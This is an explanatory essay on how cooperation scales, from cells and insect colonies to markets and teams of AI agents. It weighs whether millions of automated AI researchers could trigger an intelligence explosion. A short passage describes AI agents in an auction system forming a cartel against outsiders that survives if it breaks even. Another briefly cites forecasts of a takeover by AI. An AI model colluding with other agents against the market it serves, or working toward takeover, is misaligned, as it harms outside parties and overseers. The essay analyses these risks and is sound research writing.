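Even a sensible division of work can fail if members gain by neglecting their share. Evolution has solved this problem several times. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how parts that could once reproduce alone came to reproduce only within a larger whole. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells formed animals and plants, and some insects formed colonies with sterile workers. These transitions happened even though natural selection favours any part that reproduces at the expense of the others.

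Stuart West and colleagues argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015) that a transition requires members to cooperate and come to depend on one another, with almost no conflict left between them. Relatedness is one way to reduce conflict. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping if

$$rb>c,$$

where $c$ is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient's and $r$ is their genetic relatedness. An animal's body grows from a single fertilised egg, so apart from mutations its cells are genetically identical and $r$ is 1. A skin cell can leave reproduction to the egg or sperm cells because they pass on the same genes. This holds for a human body with some thirty trillion cells as much as for a tiny worm.

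Family structure affects whether selection favors helping in insect colonies. If a queen mates with only one male, a worker is on average as closely related to her siblings as she would be to her own offspring ($r=0.5$ for both). Selection then favors helping if it produces even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If the queen mates equally with two males, average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.375, and selection favors helping only if a worker raises more than four extra siblings for every three offspring she gives up.

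Honeybee queens now mate with many males, so workers have partly different interests. Some workers lay their own eggs, but other workers usually find and eat them. This policing removes most of the benefit of cheating. Bodies have similar safeguards against cancer, in which a line of cells multiplies at the body's expense, but the safeguards sometimes fail.

The idea of genetic relatedness does not apply directly to AI agents. Copies of one language model are identical, much like the cells of a body, but their instructions can give them opposing aims. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, they have no common interest in the price.

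### How cells come to share larger goals

Shared genes explain why cells benefit from cooperating, but not how they coordinate to build an organ. The biologist Michael Levin proposed an explanation in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), which compares living systems by the scale, in space and time, of the goals they can pursue. A single cell keeps its own chemistry within certain limits, while a group of cells can restore the shape of a whole limb.

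Channels called gap junctions connect many neighbouring cells and let electrical and chemical signals pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of another. The receiving cell cannot tell such a signal from one it produced itself. Levin argues that connected cells therefore share a memory and can hardly exploit one another, since whatever affects one soon affects the other. If a cell loses these connections, its goals shrink to its own survival and reproduction, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. Levin interprets some cancers this way.

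Experiments on frogs support parts of this account. Levin and colleagues produced tadpoles with eyes and jaws in the wrong places, and many still developed largely normal faces because the organs moved along unusual paths. This meets the test that a group returns to its aim after a disturbance. In other tadpoles, changing the voltage across cell membranes reduced the number of tumours caused by cancer genes. These results show that electrical signals influence growth, but biologists can describe the results as feedback without mentioning goals.

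Agents that shared memory so directly could not give the independent judgements that make a vote accurate.

### Prices without a common goal

People who share neither genes nor aims can still coordinate through prices, as Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to other materials. They can make these decisions from the price alone, without knowing why it rose. The price is easy to keep in mind because it remains a single number however many people buy and sell.

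A market therefore shows that coordination does not require a group goal. It may recover from a disturbance, but like the crowd leaving a stadium, it does so because its members pursue their separate aims. Prices can also mislead. If a factory can pollute a river for free, the price of its products does not include the damage.

Agents also have to trade in a way that produces useful prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) examines double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Human traders usually reach a price that balances supply and demand, even though each knows only their own costs or preferences. According to the paper, language models are not guaranteed to do the same.

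### Agents governed by auctions

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, used auctions to decide which agent works on a task next. Each agent has a fixed bid and a rule for when it can take part. The highest eligible bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and any reward goes to the agent that earned it. Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a checker bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10:

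| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain if the answer is right | Gain if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Solver | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Checker | 8 | 10 or 0 | 2 | −8 |

At first, only the checker loses money on a wrong answer. But a checker that keeps paying for bad solutions goes bankrupt, and the solver loses its buyer. In this way, the final reward gradually affects agents that acted much earlier. The system also charges all agents rent, creates variations of the richest ones and replaces bankrupt ones with corrected versions. A new agent bids slightly more than its competitors, so it gets at least one chance to act.

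The paper's main result on mathematics is that agents running Llama 3.1 8B, each limited to short outputs, improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent correct. The 57.0 per cent comes from the best run. On average, the auction system scored 43.9 per cent, lower than the 51.9 per cent scored by a single agent without these limits.

On financial research, the multi-agent system averaged 52.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 for a single agent. Without the auctions, the average fell to 48.0 per cent. It fell to 33.5 without variations of successful agents and to 26.0 without replacements for failed ones. Selecting agents therefore contributed more than the auctions did on this task.

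The agents also avoid many conflicts, such as overwriting each other's work, because only one acts at a time. For the same reason, adding agents does not make the group faster. The designers chose the task and the reward, so the system does not show that a common goal can arise from trade alone.

Identical agents may not suit a market. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) explains that competition between perfect copies leaves them no expected profit, so they have no reason to risk taking part. But with too little competition, prices collapse and agents that did useful work earlier receive almost nothing. In the paper's experiments, agents with somewhat different costs and methods could make a profit, and they solved more tasks than a centrally managed system.

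Agents can also cooperate against the rest of the market. Payments between members of a cartel cancel out, so Qi and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy removes a cartel only if the cartel loses money in dealings with outsiders. A cartel that breaks even can survive and may become a monopoly.

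## Forecasts that count on millions of AI researchers

About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents organised themselves on a message board in July 2026. Some forecasts predict that millions of AI researchers working in parallel will make AI improve much faster. Whether they will depends partly on how much a research group gains from each new member.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains how AI systems that take over AI research and development (R&D) could cause an intelligence explosion, an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better software would let a company run more or better AI researchers on the same computers, and those researchers would find further improvements.

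Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, also estimate how many AI researchers one company could run:

1. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day.
2. In a test of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which count here as one researcher's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for an error of a factor of ten either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

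Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate that one company could run millions of AI researchers assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems, and that the company will use its computing capacity for nothing else. The estimate is also only a headcount, so it does not show how much the last million researchers would add.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, such progress could bring much longer lives and great material abundance, but also a takeover by AI or by the people who control it. A takeover could be very hard to reverse, and faster progress leaves people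 less time to prevent one.

### Intelligence as a social achievement

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of collective superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). It is a system of many smaller intellects that, as a whole, far outperforms any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. This is a harder test than beating the group's best member, because existing cognitive systems include companies and whole scientific communities. Bostrom thought such a system would do best on problems that divide easily into parts.

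In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always grown by becoming social. In their account, primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, and language let people build on knowledge that no one person could have worked out. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored some of this knowledge outside individuals. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from societies of people and AI agents, and think the idea of a single godlike machine is almost certainly wrong.

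Their historical examples support large groups but not relying on numbers alone, since each example adds a new way to store or share knowledge as well as more members. They draw the same conclusion, and want designers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents. They also report that reasoning models improve by simulating a debate between several points of view within one chain of thought, which suggests that a group may be unnecessary. A single model that can do this gets some of the benefits of a group without having to reconcile separate agents.

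In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), Petter Holme objects that humanity's collective intelligence does not show that a society of agents would be collectively intelligent, because groups of people also produce collective stupidity.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. It draws on List and Pettit's theory of group agency to suggest that many human-level agents could form, for example, a fully automated corporation with aims and beliefs distinct from its members'. Such a corporation might need fewer layers of management than a human one, because an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee.

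Genewein and colleagues write that it is an open research question how far a group of near-identical language models can achieve more than its members could separately. Human groups gain both from working in parallel and from combining different specialisms. Today's agents often specialise only superficially, by following different instructions, and their gains often come from working in parallel.

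### What a thousand times as many researchers would add

Economists often assume that research output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, $\lambda$ (lambda):

$$\text{research output}\propto N^{\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in the same time. If it is below 1, each newcomer adds less than the one before, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A company that replaced 2,000 human researchers with 2 million equally good AI researchers would have 1,000 times as many, with very different results depending on $\lambda$:

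| $\lambda$ | Output with 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much |
| 0.6 | 63 times as much |
| 0.7 | 126 times as much |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much |
| 1.4 | About 15,800 times as much |

The last two rows correspond to assumptions in well-known forecasts. The futurist Ramez Naam points out that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) contains an illustrative model in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues use a central value of 1.40, at which doubling the researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. Two separate teams of a hundred would then achieve less in total than one team of two hundred. This is possible if researchers greatly help one another, the opposite of stepping on toes, but it is an extraordinary assumption to extend to millions.

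Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated $\lambda$ for teams of agents in his essay *Swarm scaling* (2026). He found a value between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the newsletter Understanding AI quotes him as saying this is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. In one of his examples, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could work about twice as fast. Since $4^{0.5}=2$, this example gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.5. With $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7, ten times as many agents would work about three to five times as fast.

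At the middle of Ord's range, a thousandfold increase still multiplies output by 63, which would be an enormous change in any field of research. But a value that describes small teams may not hold for a million agents. In Gunther's scalability law, for example, output at first rises almost in proportion to the number of agents and later falls.

### Whether progress keeps accelerating

An intelligence explosion requires more than a single jump in output. Each improvement has to speed up the next one, even though the easiest ideas are already gone. In Chan and colleagues' model, software of quality $A$ improves at the rate

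$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is the effective number of researchers and $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, they assume, $E$ doubles whenever $A$ doubles. Progress then accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, that is, if the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

The first row of the next table uses Chan and colleagues' central values. The other rows use a $\lambda$ of 0.6, from the middle of Ord's range. The second row keeps Chan and colleagues' $\beta$, and the third keeps their ratio instead.

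| Values | Effect of twice as many researchers | Effect of harder ideas | Growth rate after software quality doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=1.40$, $\beta=1.01$ | × 2.64 | ÷ 2.01 | × 1.31 |
| $\lambda=0.60$, $\beta=1.01$ | × 1.52 | ÷ 2.01 | × 0.75 |
| $\lambda=0.60$, $\beta=0.433$ | × 1.52 | ÷ 1.35 | × 1.12 |

With the first set of values, each doubling of quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With the second set, progress slows. With the third, progress accelerates but takes about three years to become ten times as fast.

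A low $\lambda$ for agents therefore does not rule out an explosion. If software quality and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates, those rates determine only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. If human researchers also had a $\lambda$ of 0.6, ideas must have been getting harder to find more slowly than Chan and colleagues' $\beta$ implies, and the third row applies. The second row applies only if agents get in each other's way much more than human researchers did. Ord found that agents and people do so about equally, though according to Clark he had hoped for a lower $\lambda$ for agents. Clark thinks the result means that teams of agents could make an explosion more likely.

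The ratio is uncertain. Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three subfields of AI, which gives central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the subfields, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1. The study measured research labour by the number of published authors. Computing power was growing rapidly in the same period, so some of the progress the study attributes to researchers may have come from better hardware. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true ratio could be higher.

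A shortage of computing power could also directly limit what a very large group achieves. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, and if their number grew a thousandfold while the stock of chips stayed fixed, each would have a thousandth as much. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this bottleneck mixed, because nobody knows to what extent small experiments can replace large ones.

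### A ceiling on useful researchers

Chan and colleagues' equation lets output rise with $N^\lambda$ without limit, which implausibly implies that a company could make any amount of progress in ten minutes by using enough researchers. Trammell (2026) objects to this feature of the standard models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over.

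Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling to the model. Useful research effort equals the number of researchers or the number that can work productively at the same time, whichever is smaller. If a company has a million AI researchers but can use only 10,000 at once, the other 990,000 add nothing until the ceiling rises. It rises with "parallelization technology", Trammell's term for tools and methods that help to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results.

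The outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises compared with the number of researchers. Trammell gives no figures for this, but Chan and colleagues' ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ can illustrate his three cases. Suppose the ceiling already limits research and the number of researchers doubles whenever software quality does.

- **The ceiling at least doubles too.** It never falls further behind, and progress accelerates as in the standard models.
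- **The ceiling rises by between 65 and 100 per cent.** More and more researchers are superfluous, but there is still an explosion, only a slower one.
- **The ceiling rises by 65 per cent.** This just makes up for ideas getting harder to find, so progress continues at a steady rate without accelerating.

If the ceiling rises more slowly than that, progress slows. The 65 per cent threshold comes from $2^{\beta/\lambda}$, so it is the same for the first and third rows of the earlier table.

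Adding agents can speed up research only so much, partly because some steps have to wait for others. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are finished. Suppose a project has 100 steps of one day each, and the longest chain of dependent steps has 20. One agent would need 100 days, and even a million agents would need 20. In AI research, a training run can take three months or more. Four such runs, each building on the results of the last, take at least a year unless researchers find a way to shorten the runs or to improve a finished model without a new one.

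The other is coordination, because a million researchers have to choose different plans, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Trammell thinks that AI researchers may be much better at this than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experimental records. He expects the change from human to AI researchers to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once.

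Copying a model has limits too. In the online discussion *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, one contributor argues that copies of one model should collaborate better than people, partly because any additional training can be applied to all of them. A commenter replies that training a model for one task tends to make it slightly worse at others, so a company could not train a million copies differently and merge them into one model that has learned everything.

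Copies also tend to think alike, which limits a research group much as correlated errors limit a vote. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. He calls the lack of diversity in today's models a severe but not permanent limitation, because artificial neural networks are much easier to change than human brains.

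### From ten agents to ten thousand

Anthropic tested teams of up to 100 agents for the system card of Claude Opus 5.5. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and that adding more helped much less. After two hours, the team of 100 was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but the smaller teams caught up later, so the additional agents mainly saved time.

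OpenAI used a much larger team for mathematics. In September 2026 it announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in 88 hours. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a proof that, when an outside force acts on the fluid, solutions can "blow up", or stop being smooth, in finite time. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force if it is smooth.

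OpenAI released the proof as a preprint, which does not require peer review. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards its million-dollar prize for a solution only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have accepted it. The institute therefore cannot award the prize before autumn 2028, and for now the result is best called a claimed proof.

Even if the proof is correct, it does not show that the problem needed 10,000 agents. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent AI at OpenAI, has said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that the company had not tested this because such runs are expensive. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, and gave most of it to the new model. Brown has represented this work publicly, so he has little personal reason to play it down, although crediting the model also benefits OpenAI.

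The run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work by one agent. If Ord's range held for a team this large, 10,000 agents would be 100 to 630 times as fast as one. A single agent would have needed between one and six years, and a team of 1,000 between 12 and 18 days. These figures assume that a smaller team would eventually reach the same result instead of getting stuck, which OpenAI has not tested.

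Some evidence suggests that teams can also do things a single agent cannot. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley in which teams scored higher on some benchmarks than single agents given plenty of time and computing power. On one task, only the team finished. It is unclear whether this holds beyond a few examples.

### Faster or more intelligent

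Naam concludes from the evidence so far that adding agents helps much more with speed than with solving harder problems. In his view, the clearest results from larger teams show logarithmic gains or worse. With logarithmic gains, each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same number of points. If 10 agents score 50 and 100 score 55, it takes a million to score 75.

Such gains could not sustain an intelligence explosion. Each doubling of software quality would double the number of researchers, which would add a fixed amount to research output. But if ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, each doubling requires a fixed percentage more research than the last, and that increase eventually exceeds the fixed amount. Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This is weaker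 evidence about large teams, since agents use tokens for many things besides experiments, and a shortage of chips could have limited experiments.

Naam is right that nobody has measured a $\lambda$ of 1 or more in large agent teams, but a test score doesn't measure research output. Suppose 100 agents reach a score in two hours and 10 agents reach the same score in eight. The extra 90 agents don't raise the final score, but ten times as many agents work four times as fast, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.6. The growth models depend on the rate of progress, so completion times are more relevant to them than final scores, at least for problems that a smaller team would eventually solve.

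Running experiments sooner does not make a team more intelligent, but in AI research it helps produce a more intelligent model sooner, and that model can take over the research. Brown does not expect agent teams to make AI research a hundred times as fast any time soon, though he does not rule out a threefold speedup. That would matter a great deal to anyone trying to keep up with AI, but it is far below what the forecasts derive from millions of researchers.

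Another reply to Naam is that agents have only just begun to learn teamwork. Brown explained that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models together with other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to achieve objectives jointly. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes that he had expected people to have to design agent organisations carefully, much as they build a company. He now thinks AI can learn to organise work too. His view rests more on experience with recent products than on measurements of large teams, but it suggests that results from older models may understate what trained teams can do.

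Better tools may also raise the ceiling. Cursor's planners and workers are a small example of Trammell's parallelization technology. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, Cursor had to build its own system for tracking code changes because the standard software could not keep up with agents saving 1,000 changes a second. The agents also maintained a short guide to surprising discoveries, which every new agent received. Such tools let more agents work on one program, but a single project cannot show whether the ceiling will keep rising as fast as the number of agents.

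Trammell proposes to measure this directly. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. At some size, new agents would mostly repeat one another's work or take more effort to coordinate than they contribute. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how far that point moves.
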